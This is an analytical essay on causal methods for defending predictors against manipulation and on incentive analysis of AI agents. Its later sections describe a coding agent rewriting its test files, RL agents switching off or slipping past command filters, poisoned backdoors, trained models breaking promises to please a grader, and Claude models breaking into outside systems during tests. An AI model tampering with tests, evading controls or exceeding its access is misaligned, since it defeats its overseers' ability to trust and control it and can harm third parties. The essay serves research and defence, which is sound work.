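where *Y* is the quality that the classifier tries to predict. If *I*(*f*) is positive, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The "after" is a counterfactual, given each person's original features.

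Evasion fits Miller and colleagues' definition of gaming, although they write about incentives rather than intruders. A spammer who rewords a message changes how the filter classifies it, but the message is still spam.

Whether a classifier encourages improvement or gaming depends on how hard the features are to change, as well as on whether they are causes of the outcome. Suppose *X* causes the outcome *Y*, *Y* causes *Z*, and the classifier rewards a high *Z*. If it is easier to raise *X* and *Z* together than to raise *Z* alone, people will raise both, and *Y* will rise with *X*. The classifier then encourages improvement even though it uses only an effect of the outcome.

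Miller and colleagues' main theorem is that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement could also be used to find out which way causation runs. Given the data and the cost of changing each feature, such a procedure returns a classifier with *I*(*f*) above zero, or reports failure if none exists.

She starts with two variables, *A* and *B*, that she knows are directly linked, though she doesn't know which causes the other. She names *B* as the outcome to improve and sets the costs so that people can change *A* for free, while any other change costs more than the best verdict is worth. If *B* causes *A*, changing *A* does nothing to *B*, so no classifier can encourage improvement and the procedure has to report failure. If *A* causes *B*, some change to *A* raises *B* on average and a classifier can reward that change, so the procedure has to return a classifier that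 encourages improvement. (To reward the right change, the classifier needs each person's original value of *A*, so the proof adds a copy of *A* that is too expensive to alter.) Finding the direction of every link in a graph takes one run per link.

Observational data alone cannot in general determine these causal directions, so anyone who succeeds in designing for improvement must have had causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment. Later theorems similarly show that an agent robust to enough changes must have learned a causal model.

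The proof assumes that wherever *A* causes *B*, some change to *A* raises the average of *B*. This holds in a broad class of models that add noise to a function of the causes. It fails if, for example, *B* is *A* multiplied by noise that averages zero, since *A* then affects only how widely *B* varies. Miller and colleagues add that theirs is not a hardness result. They argue that designers cannot avoid causal inference, which is often feasible.

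A security team faces a similar problem, although it isn't trying to improve spammers' behavior. It needs to know which features people can change without changing the outcome, and it can't learn this from the correlations in its archive.

### A calculation with three features

Suppose an online marketplace wants to predict the quality of a seller's service, *Y*. It knows how experienced his staff are, *X*1, which affects quality. It also has his average review score, *X*2, and a score from secret test purchases, *X*3, both of which reflect quality. The equations, with independent noise, are

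*Y* = *X*1 + noise of variance 1

*X*2 = *Y* + noise of variance 0.25

*X*3 = *Y* + noise of variance 1

The seller can buy fake reviews, which shift *X*2, but he cannot influence the test purchases.

The best predictor weights each piece of evidence by the inverse of its noise variance, so reviews count four times as much as either of the others. With *X*1 and *X*2, the prediction is 0.2*X*1 + 0.8*X*2 and its average squared error is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the seller adds 3 to his review score, the prediction rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 while quality stays the same, so the error becomes 0.2 + 2.4² = 5.96.

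| Features used | Error with honest reviews | Error with reviews shifted by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *X*1, *X*2 and *X*3 | 0.17 | 4.17 |
| *X*1 and *X*2 | 0.2 | 5.96 |
| *X*1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X*1 and *X*3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A cautious marketplace might use only the cause, *X*1. This is safe, but it doubles the error without improving security, because the seller can't manipulate *X*3 either. Effects of *Y*, such as *X*3, are good evidence when the seller can't manipulate them.

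Ignoring the reviews is a mistake if the seller can shift them only slightly. The predictor using *X*1 and *X*2 has a lower error than the one using *X*1 and *X*3 when the shift is below about 0.68.

### Prediction-intervention games

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study this choice as a Stackelberg game. The leader, here the marketplace, publishes a predictor *f*. The follower, here the seller, responds with an intervention *e* from a set *E* of allowed interventions. The leader's problem is to

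choose *f* to minimise the maximum of *R*ₑ(*f*) over all *e* in *B*(*f*)

where *B*(*f*) is the set of interventions in *E* that maximise *V*ₑ(*f*)

*R*ₑ(*f*) is the leader's expected error under intervention *e*, and *V*ₑ(*f*) is the follower's utility. The maximum is needed because several responses may be equally good for the follower, and the leader prepares for the one that is worst for itself. The follower's utility need not be the opposite of the leader's. For example, a seller wants a high prediction and doesn't care whether it is accurate.

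To specify *E*, the leader adds an intervention node to the causal graph and draws an arrow from it to every feature that the follower can alter. The node never has an arrow directly to *Y*, so the follower can affect the outcome only through its causes. He may replace the equation of each feature he can alter with any other. He can fix the feature's value, randomise it or make it depend on the feature's old causes. He may also use new inputs from a list that the leader specifies, as long as no feature ends up causing itself.

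The leader therefore needs to know what the follower can manipulate, but not what he wants. Earlier causal versions of the game required the leader to know the follower's costs or to deploy several predictors and watch the responses. Kühne and colleagues assume, however, that the follower can work out his utility under every intervention, either by knowing the equations or by experimenting. They also show that a population of individuals who each respond to their own circumstances has the same effect on the leader's error as a single follower who sets one rule for everyone.

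Their examples involve insurers, lenders and search engines. Applying the game to intrusion or fraud extends their work, but their theorems cover a follower whose only aim is to make the predictor wrong.

### Invariant sets and the stable blanket

In the marketplace, {*X*1} is an invariant set. Its relation to quality stays the same under every allowed intervention, because experienced staff improve quality as much after the seller buys fake reviews as before. The set {*X*1, *X*3} is also invariant, but neither set remains invariant if *X*2 is added.

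The direct causes of *Y* always form an invariant set in this framework. A follower who wants a better prediction from a model that uses only those causes has to change the causes themselves, and the outcome then responds as it always did. But the example shows that the causes may waste evidence. The *stable blanket*, which Pfister and colleagues introduced in earlier work, keeps more of it. To build the set:

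1. Take the direct causes of *Y*.
2. Add the direct effects of *Y*, leaving out any that the follower can alter and any that lie downstream of an effect he can alter.
3. Add the other direct causes of the effects that remain.

In the marketplace example, this gives {*X*1, *X*3}. The third step matters if, for example, the results of the test purchases also depend on which courier delivered them. The marketplace then needs to know the courier, or it will mistake a courier's slow delivery for a bad seller.

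Kühne and colleagues call the manipulable effects and everything downstream of them *forbidden*. They prove that among predictors that use no forbidden feature, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest error under every allowed intervention. This holds because once the leader knows the features in the blanket, the other permitted features add no information about *Y*.

This doesn't show that the blanket is better in the game, because the follower may respond differently to different predictors. But for two classes of follower, the blanket does at least as well as the causes alone.

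The first class consists of followers who want to maximise the leader's error. Under any intervention such a follower chooses against the blanket, predicting from the causes alone would give at least as much error. The worst-case error with the blanket is therefore no greater than with the causes alone.

The other class consists of followers who want a high, or low, average prediction and whose penalty for intervening does not depend on the predictor. Since both sets are invariant, both predictors are right on average under every intervention, so their average predictions are equal. The follower therefore picks the same interventions against either predictor, and under each of these the blanket's error is no larger than the other set's.

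Many attackers belong to neither class. A fraudster usually needs a score below some cutoff and gains nothing from lowering it further, so his utility does not depend on the average prediction. Kühne and colleagues give an example in which a follower outside the two classes reverses the ordering, and its numbers can describe a payment system. Suppose half the payments through channel 0 and a third of those through channel 1 are fraudulent, and the merchant chooses the channel. A monitoring signal identifies exactly which payments in channel 1 are fraudulent but gives no information about fraud in channel 0. The channel is a cause of fraud, and the stable blanket contains both the channel and the signal.

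Now suppose the system approves any payment with a predicted probability of fraud below 0.6, and channel 1 is slightly cheaper for the merchant. If the system uses only the channel, it predicts 1/2 for channel 0 and 1/3 for channel 1 and approves everything, so the merchant takes channel 1. The squared error is 2/9. If the system also uses the signal, it refuses a third of the payments in channel 1. The merchant moves to channel 0, where the signal gives no evidence of fraud and the system still approves everything. The error rises to 1/4, and the share of fraud among approved payments rises from a third to a half. (In the original example the follower wants the average squared prediction to be small, which leads to the same choices and the same errors.) The defender would need some idea of the merchant's goals to foresee this, even though the method is meant to work without one.

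### When the blanket is the best possible defence

To get a guarantee that holds whatever the follower's goal, the leader can minimise her worst error over all the interventions in *E*, since the follower's actual choice cannot cause a larger error. Under certain conditions, a predictor based on the blanket has the lowest worst-case error of all predictors, including those that use forbidden features.

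One sufficient condition is that the follower can replace every manipulable effect of *Y* with pure noise, whatever else he does, and that no effect of *Y* he can't alter directly lies downstream of one he can. The proof starts from any intervention and adds the noise. The forbidden features then carry no information about *Y* beyond what the permitted ones contain, so the predictor based on the blanket is the best possible. Its error is the same as before, because the noise doesn't reach the features it uses. Every other predictor therefore does at least as badly once the noise is added.

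The marketplace meets this condition if the seller can add enough random reviews to obscure his genuine ones. No predictor can then guarantee an error below 0.5.

But suppose he can only add a constant of at most 3 to his score. The reviews then always retain some information, and Kühne and colleagues' assumption fails, as they warn it can when shifts are bounded. A predictor that puts about 5% of its weight on the reviews and splits the rest equally between *X*1 and *X*3 has a worst-case error of 0.474, slightly better than the blanket. This advantage disappears if the attacker can tailor the shift to each case. An attacker who knew every seller's true quality, and moved each review score by 3 in whichever direction increased the error, would raise this predictor's error to about 0.64. Attackers in security often tailor their changes to each input, which is a reason to prefer the blanket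 even when the size of the changes is limited.

The requirement about downstream effects also matters. Suppose a room is occupied half the time and has a light that an intruder can control and a camera that detects people. The camera is always right when the light is on and wrong with probability *p* when it is off. People in the room also use the light, so it is an effect of occupancy that the intruder can alter, and the camera is downstream of it. The stable blanket therefore excludes both and is empty, so the leader can do no better with it than predict 1/2 every time, for a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses the light and the camera has an error of at most *p*(1 − *p*) whatever the intruder does, which is 0.09 if *p* is 0.1. The rule discards a good camera because the intruder can make it slightly less accurate. Kühne and colleagues, who give this example in abstract form, prove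 that for regression, every graph that breaks the requirement has equations under which some other predictor beats the blanket.

Even where the blanket is worst-case optimal, using it may reduce accuracy against a follower who isn't trying to cause errors. In one example, the blanket has an error of 1 against a follower who wants low predictions. A predictor that uses manipulable features has an error of 2/3 against the same follower, but 4/3 in the worst case. Strategic training involves a similar tradeoff.

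### Experiments with simulated and real followers

Kühne and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data with five features. *X*1 and *X*2 cause *Y*, *X*3 and *X*4 are effects of *Y*, and *X*5 depends on *X*4. The follower could shift *X*1 and *X*4 up to a limit, and a neural network computed the shifts.

In a version with linear equations, using the causes alone gives an error of 0.16 at every limit. The equations imply that the stable blanket, which adds *X*3, has a constant error of about 0.083. A predictor that uses all five features starts at about 0.016, but shifting *X*4 by 1 in every case would raise its error to about 0.35, and the follower in the experiment could choose more effective shifts. Without an attack, this predictor's error is about a fifth of the blanket's, so choosing between them by their accuracy on ordinary data would select the one that is vulnerable to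 manipulation.

With nonlinear equations, the leader had to learn her predictors from 50,000 observations. The ordering was the same, but the errors of the two invariant predictors now rose somewhat as the follower's limit increased. For the predictor that used only the causes, the whole increase came from fitting errors, because the follower moved cases into regions where the learned function was inaccurate. More training data reduced this effect but did not stabilise the predictor that used all five features. An attacker who can alter a feature in the invariant set may therefore still evade a learned model by finding inputs that it gets wrong, even though the true relation hasn't changed.

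The other experiment used a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and light sensors at three positions. The task was to predict whether the infrared reading at the first position exceeded a threshold. The leader could use the three colour settings and the readings at the second and third positions. The follower wanted low predictions and could interfere at the third position with an extra lamp and a polarising filter. The experimenters let him choose from up to 24 of 49 listed settings.

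The follower could lower the average prediction only when the leader used every feature. When he had a wide choice of settings, he also made the predictor with every feature the least accurate of all. When he had at least five settings to choose from, the most accurate predictor used the colours and the sensors at the second position.

The published information about the device suggests that the sensors are related only through the colour settings. A leader who relied on it would have used just the colours instead, since they would then form the stable blanket. But tests on the training data contradicted the published information, perhaps because background light reaches all the sensors. Kühne and colleagues found the better set without a graph. They collected data under three conditions, tested each of the 128 possible sets of features for invariance across the conditions, and kept the invariant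 sets that predicted best, which left only one.

This is encouraging for defenders who don't have a reliable graph, but a relation that is stable across past conditions may still break under attack. Another of their examples shows the danger of a weak stability test. A feature agrees with the outcome 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in three training conditions. The best yes-or-no prediction from that feature is the same in all three, so a method that checks only the prediction accepts it. In a fourth condition, the feature agrees with the outcome only 20% of the time, while a classifier based on the cause is right 75% of the time in all four conditions. Their own test would have rejected the feature because its exact relation to the outcome already varied during training. But no test can detect a change that the training conditions don't contain, and an attacker can choose a condition that nobody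 has seen.

### Do causal predictors leak less?

A stable link to the outcome may also help to keep training data confidential. Membership inference works partly because models tend to be more accurate, or more confident, on their training records than on new ones. In 2020, Shruti Tople, Amit Sharma and Aditya Nori argued that this gap is smaller for models based on causal features, particularly when the new records come from a different population, which makes these models less vulnerable to the attack. The argument is plausible for models that do generalise better. However, a flexible model can still memorise individual records through causal features, and a rare combination of causes might identify a person on its own. Choosing causal features therefore doesn't replace a method such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model.

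### What the defender has to know

The method defends against evasion but not against poisoning, because the leader learns the relation between features and outcome from her training data and has to trust them. Someone who could alter those data might make a manipulable feature look invariant. The game does not cover model theft, because the follower can only change features. The method is poorly suited to indirect prompt injection, because a language model agent often has to read the text that the attacker controls and so cannot drop it from the inputs. The game also does not cover reward tampering, because the predictor takes no actions.

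Dropping a feature can also hurt honest people. American credit scores traditionally counted cards on which a person was an authorised user, so companies began to sell places on strangers' well-kept accounts. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment. The scoring company FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore these accounts. It reduced their weight instead, after warnings that ignoring them might break a rule meant to protect spouses who share an account. Excluding them would have left overall accuracy about the same, but made the scores less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

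Above all, the defender has to know which features the attacker can affect, directly or indirectly. She can usually read the stable blanket off the graph of her training data, even if the attacker's changes add new arrows, but not if he can base one change on the results of an earlier one. Kühne and colleagues assume he cannot. They consider this realistic for someone who edits an application before submitting it, but less so for someone who changes one feature, watches the system respond and then changes another, as attackers do when they probe a filter.

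The blanket can do worse than the simpler choice if the analyst misjudges what the seller can reach. Suppose the marketplace's seller learns to recognise the test buyers and treats them so well that *X*3 rises by 3. The predictor based on *X*1 and *X*3 gives the test purchases half the weight, so its error rises from 0.5 to 2.75. The predictor that uses only *X*1 still has an error of 1.

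## Analysing what the learning system itself has reason to control

A coding agent, unlike the marketplace's predictor, takes actions, so it can tamper with its reward by rewriting the tests it is meant to pass. An analyst needs a graph in which the decision node belongs to the learning system to foresee this.

Decision analysts first drew influence diagrams to help people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues instead put a system's training objective in the utility node and use the diagram to predict what a system that does well on that objective will do. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that such predictions, though imperfect, require no knowledge of how the system is built. The analyst only has to assume that the system is capable enough to do what serves its goal. This suits large neural networks, whose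 workings nobody fully understands. The analyst also has better information than a defender who models a spammer, because the owners of a learning system wrote its objective and usually decided what it observes and what it can change.

### Three incentive tests

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a broken program. In the diagram, the decision *D* is its edits and the utility *U* is the number of tests that pass. The agent reads the bug report and the name of the person who sent it, and *U* depends on the finished program and the test file. The table lists the other variables and applies three tests from *Agent Incentives*. (The paper's own examples are a grade predictor and a content recommender, so the application to test files goes beyond it.)

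| Variable | Causes | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B*: the bug | noise | yes | yes | no |
| *R*: the bug report | *B* | yes | yes | no |
| *N*: the reporter's name | noise | no | no | no |
| *K*: the tests as the engineers wrote them | noise | yes | no | no |
| *C*: the program after the edits | *B* and *D* | yes | no | yes |
| *T*: the test file after the edits | *K* and *D* | yes | no | yes |
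| *M*: the users' satisfaction | *C* | no | no | no |

The tests return "yes" if some set of equations matching the diagram would produce the incentive, and "no" otherwise. Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds for any diagram with a single decision.

Before applying the tests, the analyst deletes the arrows from observations that cannot help the agent. An observation cannot help if it carries no information about *U* once the agent knows its other observations and its decision. The analyst can check this from the graph alone using *d-separation*, a standard criterion for whether information can flow along any path between two variables. The reporter's name affects nothing except the decision, so the analyst deletes its arrow. The report's arrow stays because the report carries information about the bug, which affects how many tests pass.

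A variable *X* has *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing *X*'s equation as well as its own policy *π*:

max over *π* of E[*U*] < max over *π* and *g* of E[*U* when *g* replaces *X*'s equation]

The graphical test is whether a directed path leads from *X* to *U* in the pruned graph.

A variable *X* has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on *X* would change the decision *D*. The test is whether the pruned graph contains a directed path from *X* to *D*. Whether such an incentive is desirable depends on the variable. Everitt and colleagues want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but not to an applicant's race.

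Value of control takes no account of what the agent can reach. As Carey and colleagues observe, a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring that about. An *instrumental control incentive* requires reach as well. It exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision *d* for which

E[*U* if *X* had the value that *d* would have given it] ≠ E[*U*]

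where the agent's actual decision still determines everything that does not depend on *X*, and both averages are conditional on what the agent observes. The test is whether a directed path runs from *D* through *X* to *U*. The users' satisfaction fails this test. The agent affects it, but gains nothing by doing so.

Suppose there are ten tests. The broken program passes three, or eight if the agent repairs the module that the bug report names. The agent could instead rewrite the test file so that any program passes all ten, but it has time for only one of the two tasks. The best policy is to rewrite the tests, for a reward of 10. If the agent chose this policy but the test file stayed unchanged, as it would under a repair, the original tests would run on the broken program and the reward would be 3. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the test file. The graph also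 allows such an incentive over the program, but the definition rules it out here because the rewritten tests pass whether or not the program works. For the same reason, the agent does not need to read the bug report.

If the engineers instead run the tests from a copy that the agent cannot edit, there is no arrow from *D* to *T*, and the best policy is to repair the program, for a reward of 8. The agent now has an instrumental control incentive over the program and a response incentive on the report. It no longer has an instrumental control incentive over the tests, but they have value of control, because being able to set them would raise the reward from 8 to 10.

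That remaining value matters for security because access permissions sometimes fail. Carey and colleagues moved away from value of control because it overstates the incentives that shape behaviour. But value of control identifies what the system would use if a permission failed, whereas an instrumental control incentive identifies what it can already use.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests depend only on the arrows and so cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. The arrows must also be correct, and incentive analyses of a content recommender and an actor-critic learner have been wrong because their graphs were wrong.

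### Tampering with the reward function

A test file is a simple reward function, and an agent that rewrites it is tampering with its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for an agent that acts repeatedly. At each time *t*, the agent observes the state *S*ₜ, takes an action *A*ₜ and receives a reward. It tries to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. The program that computes the reward has settings Θₜ, which can change over time, but the users intend the settings Θ*. The agent therefore receives *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), while the users want it to maximise *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ*).

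Their running example is a small grid with one diamond and two rocks, which the agent can push into a goal area. The reward at each step is

Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

The user intends a setting of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts by rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both settings. If the agent steps on a square that holds a setting, that setting flips between −1 and +1.

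A standard agent makes both settings +1 and collects all three objects. Once they are in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3 per step for a result worth −1 to the users. In the diagram, the intended path from action to reward is *A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₂, and the tampering path is *A*₁ → Θ₂ → *R*₂. A design principle against tampering has to remove the tampering path and keep the intended one. Four candidate principles appear below. TI stands for time inconsistency.

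| Agent | What it maximises | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | reward under whatever settings are in force at the time | makes both settings +1, collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | reward under today's settings, expecting later actions to follow later settings | avoids the user and the settings, collects rocks |
| TI-ignoring | reward under today's settings, as if later actions would follow them too | leaves the settings alone, does not avoid the user, collects diamonds |
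| Direct learning | reward under the intended settings, which it has to infer | goes to the user to learn them, collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | reward under the settings that would have resulted from a fixed, harmless policy | works out what the user would have chosen, collects diamonds |

The two TI agents use an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent scores each possible future with the reward function it has when it chooses, so changing tomorrow's function does not improve today's score. However, its actions tomorrow will follow tomorrow's function, so it may remove rocks that it brought in the day before. A TI-considering agent plans for this, which gives it reason to preserve its settings so that its later actions keep serving its present objective. It therefore avoids the user who would correct those settings. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though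 no change were coming, so no path leads from the future settings to its reward.

Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the settings. The first assumption fails if other agents can read the reward function, because the agent could then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. For the TI-considering agent, the settings must also carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter the settings just to learn from the user's reaction.

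Everitt and colleagues say the choice between a TI-considering and a TI-ignoring agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An intruder makes the choice harder, because a TI-considering agent has reason to resist the owner's changes as well as the intruder's, while a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to resist either. Neither design distinguishes the owner from the intruder, so something outside the agent has to check who is making the change.

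Direct learning treats the intended settings as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about them. The agent cannot change what the user intended, so its only reason to interfere with the feedback is to make it more informative. This holds if the feedback does not directly affect the world or the reward, and if the user's intentions do not directly affect the world. Even then, the agent might force the user to answer questions. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to intentions. A rule that assumes a rational user does not describe corrupted feedback, and someone could exploit this by submitting false feedback.

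The counterfactual agent avoids that specification, but it has to predict what the user would have done in a world that never existed. It can do so only if the process that produces the user's updates is learnable and works the same way in both worlds. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the harmless world, such as an emergency change after a break-in.

### Tampering with the inputs

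An agent can also feed false information to an unaltered reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes it appear that the car has arrived, so the car stops driving. In their grid version, the agent and the reward function both take their input from a camera that shows a few nearby squares, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them and walking to the goal area. The path is *A*₁ → Θᴼ₂ → *O*₂ → *R*₂, where *O* is the observation and Θᴼ is the relation between the facts that matter to the task and what the camera shows.

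If the agent and its reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason not to blind it, because it needs the camera to find its way. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can blind that one and still find its way. Engineers who install a separate sensor to check on a system may therefore strengthen its incentive to tamper.

One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and observed. The designer can then reward only the exact behaviour that completes the task, which in the grid is one step up, one step to the right, and then stopping. This assumes that some fixed rule reliably completes the task. As Everitt and colleagues admit, a designer who knew that rule could usually program it directly.

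The other remedy, from Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. The agent can remove the pictures later, so it has to keep track of where the diamonds really are to predict what it will see. Pictures therefore don't increase a reward based on that estimate. The agent might then tamper with the predictive model behind the estimate, but a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to, provided that its reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also interpret the estimate correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is getting done.

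A TI-ignoring agent with rewards of this kind has no incentive for either form of tampering if all these assumptions hold. However, the proofs concern an ideal agent, and Everitt and colleagues leave practical, scalable algorithms to later work.

### When something else changes the agent's actions

So far the agent's chosen action has always taken effect. Security controls often exist to prevent that, for example by blocking a command. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ask how a learning algorithm responds. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount on later rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. To this they add a function

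*P*(*a* | *π*, *s*) = the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* if the agent's policy is *π*

The result is a *modified-action* Markov decision process. The added function can represent a command filter, a damaged robot arm or a supervisor who overrides the agent. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also represent an inspector who examines the agent's network before letting the agent act.

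Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of getting round such a control. An agent with an *adversarial state incentive* has reason to steer towards situations where the control is weaker, for instance by disabling an off switch. An agent with an *adversarial policy incentive* has reason to shape its policy so that the control does not interfere, for instance by looking harmless to the inspector. Which incentives arise depends on the equation the learning algorithm solves.

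*Q-learning* estimates a value *Q* for every action in every state, using the equation

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × the average over next states *s′* of the largest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *γ* is the discount. The function *P* does not appear in it. The value of the next state comes from the best action there, even if a filter would block that action, so Q-learning finds the best policy for a world without the control. It has neither adversarial incentive.

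*Sarsa*, another standard algorithm, uses a particular next action instead of the best one. In the version Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa, this is the action the agent's policy would choose, so the algorithm ignores the control, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually taken. It learns that the control will interfere later, but values each present action as though nothing could change it, so it has only the adversarial state incentive. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, have both incentives.

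A made-up example separates the three responses. An agent can use an approved procedure worth 6. It can also log in to a server and run a forbidden command worth 10, or a disguised version worth 9.5 that the filter does not recognise. The filter replaces nearly every forbidden command with one that does nothing. Before logging in, the agent can switch the filter off at a cost of 1. Ignoring the discount, the algorithms learn the following:

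| Algorithm | Learned behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | logs in and tries the forbidden command | almost nothing |
| Empirical Sarsa | switches the filter off, then runs the command | 9 |
| Direct reward maximisation | logs in and runs the disguised version | 9.5 |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge on such solutions if every action keeps occurring in every state from time to time, so the filter in the example has to let a few commands through. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none.

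An algorithm that ignores controls can still be unsafe. The Q-learner above tries the forbidden command every time and succeeds whenever the filter fails. Langlois and Everitt note that such an agent also will not learn to avoid damaging itself. By the same reasoning, if an intruder were replacing its commands, it would not learn to avoid places where the intruder could do this. The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, so they do not show how a large language model trained by other methods would respond to a filter.

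### What is missing without an attacker

These analyses identify which channels a system has reason to exploit and which it does not. A security team can use the first list to decide what to isolate from the system. The second list needs more care, because a system with no reason to attack a channel may also have no reason to defend it, as with the TI-ignoring agent and the Q-learner.

Everitt and colleagues argue for removing the agent's incentive to tamper with its reward process because they do not expect isolation or encryption to hold against an ever more capable agent. This is a good argument about the agent, but redesigning its objective does not affect an outsider's reasons to alter the reward function, so the owner still needs isolation and encryption against outsiders.

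A response incentive can also guide an attacker. Anyone who can submit a bug report can influence what the coding agent edits, and the engineers cannot remove that influence without making the agent useless. The diagram shows that the report matters, but it has no node for a person who might forge one, so it doesn't show how likely a forgery is or what the forger would want.

The absence of a response incentive means only that at least one optimal policy ignores the variable, and training may produce a different one. Suppose someone has poisoned the training data so that the coding agent repairs the program as usual but adds a hidden entry point whenever the reporter has a certain name. If the tests do not detect the entry point, this policy also earns 8, so it is optimal too. The table's "no" for the reporter's name is still correct, even though the system has a backdoor.

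### Whose side do trained models take?

The theory also assumes that the analyst knows what to put in the utility node. A trained model might pursue what its users want, or whatever its *grader*, the automated process that scores its output, rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the users want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents the grader prefers a certain coding style and the users prefer its opposite, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are the other way round. They then measured

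how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it − how often it does so when the users prefer it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. An earlier attempt described only one party's preference and failed because models inferred that the other parties agreed.

In causal terms, the experimenters intervened on the model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its decisions changed. They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The degree to which the model favoured one of these other parties over another changed much less.

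The same trend appeared in one test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool but could not finish its task without it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when the preferences were reversed. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

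Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Like the agent in the diagram, both had learned to pass by modifying the test files. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 for the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. This suggests that learning to tamper with tests goes with a broader tendency to do what the grader rewards, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

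The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method was also imperfect on models with known loyalties. One model trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly in three of four evaluations. The experimenters attributed this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. The o3 experiment also measured only obedience to the grader, not tampering with it.

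The results give analysts a reason to put the grader's reward in the utility node, even when developers meant the model to serve users. But reward may not be quite the right goal either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks. Each would need a different utility node, which could change the incentives.

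### Breaches that begin with the system

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found that the models were reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt at concealment. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack.

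No outsider had subverted these models. In influence-diagram terms, the testers believed that there was no arrow from the model's actions to outside systems. Those systems still had value of control, because breaking into them might help with the exercise, so the models had a reason to act on them once the arrow existed. Models can also take unauthorised actions without a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 did so online in a separate test, using internet access that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it.

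Incentive analysis therefore covers reward tampering and break-ins that a system commits to accomplish its task. It covers poisoning only where the agent itself might corrupt the feedback that trains its reward function. It does not model evasion or the theft of models and data, because the attackers are not in the diagram. For indirect prompt injection, a response incentive can identify text that an outsider could use to steer the agent, but the analysis cannot determine whose words caused a particular action.

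## Tracing a language model agent's actions to their source

Suppose a coding agent proposes to email a password file to an address its user never mentioned. To test whether a bug report the agent read led to this, the defender can change the report, which is one input to the agent's decision, and run the agent again. If the agent no longer proposes the email after this intervention, something in the report caused the proposal.

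### Judging the action instead of the text

Most defences against indirect prompt injection examine incoming text, such as emails and web pages, using a classifier or a second language model to remove whatever looks like a malicious instruction. In *AttriGuard*, a USENIX Security paper, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that an attacker can word an instruction in countless ways and a filter has learned only some of them. In one of their examples, the injected passage describes a company procedure for new employees that ends with someone sending all the company's chat messages to an outside website for an audit. The passage contains no order to ignore earlier instructions, and it got past PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to delete suspected injections.

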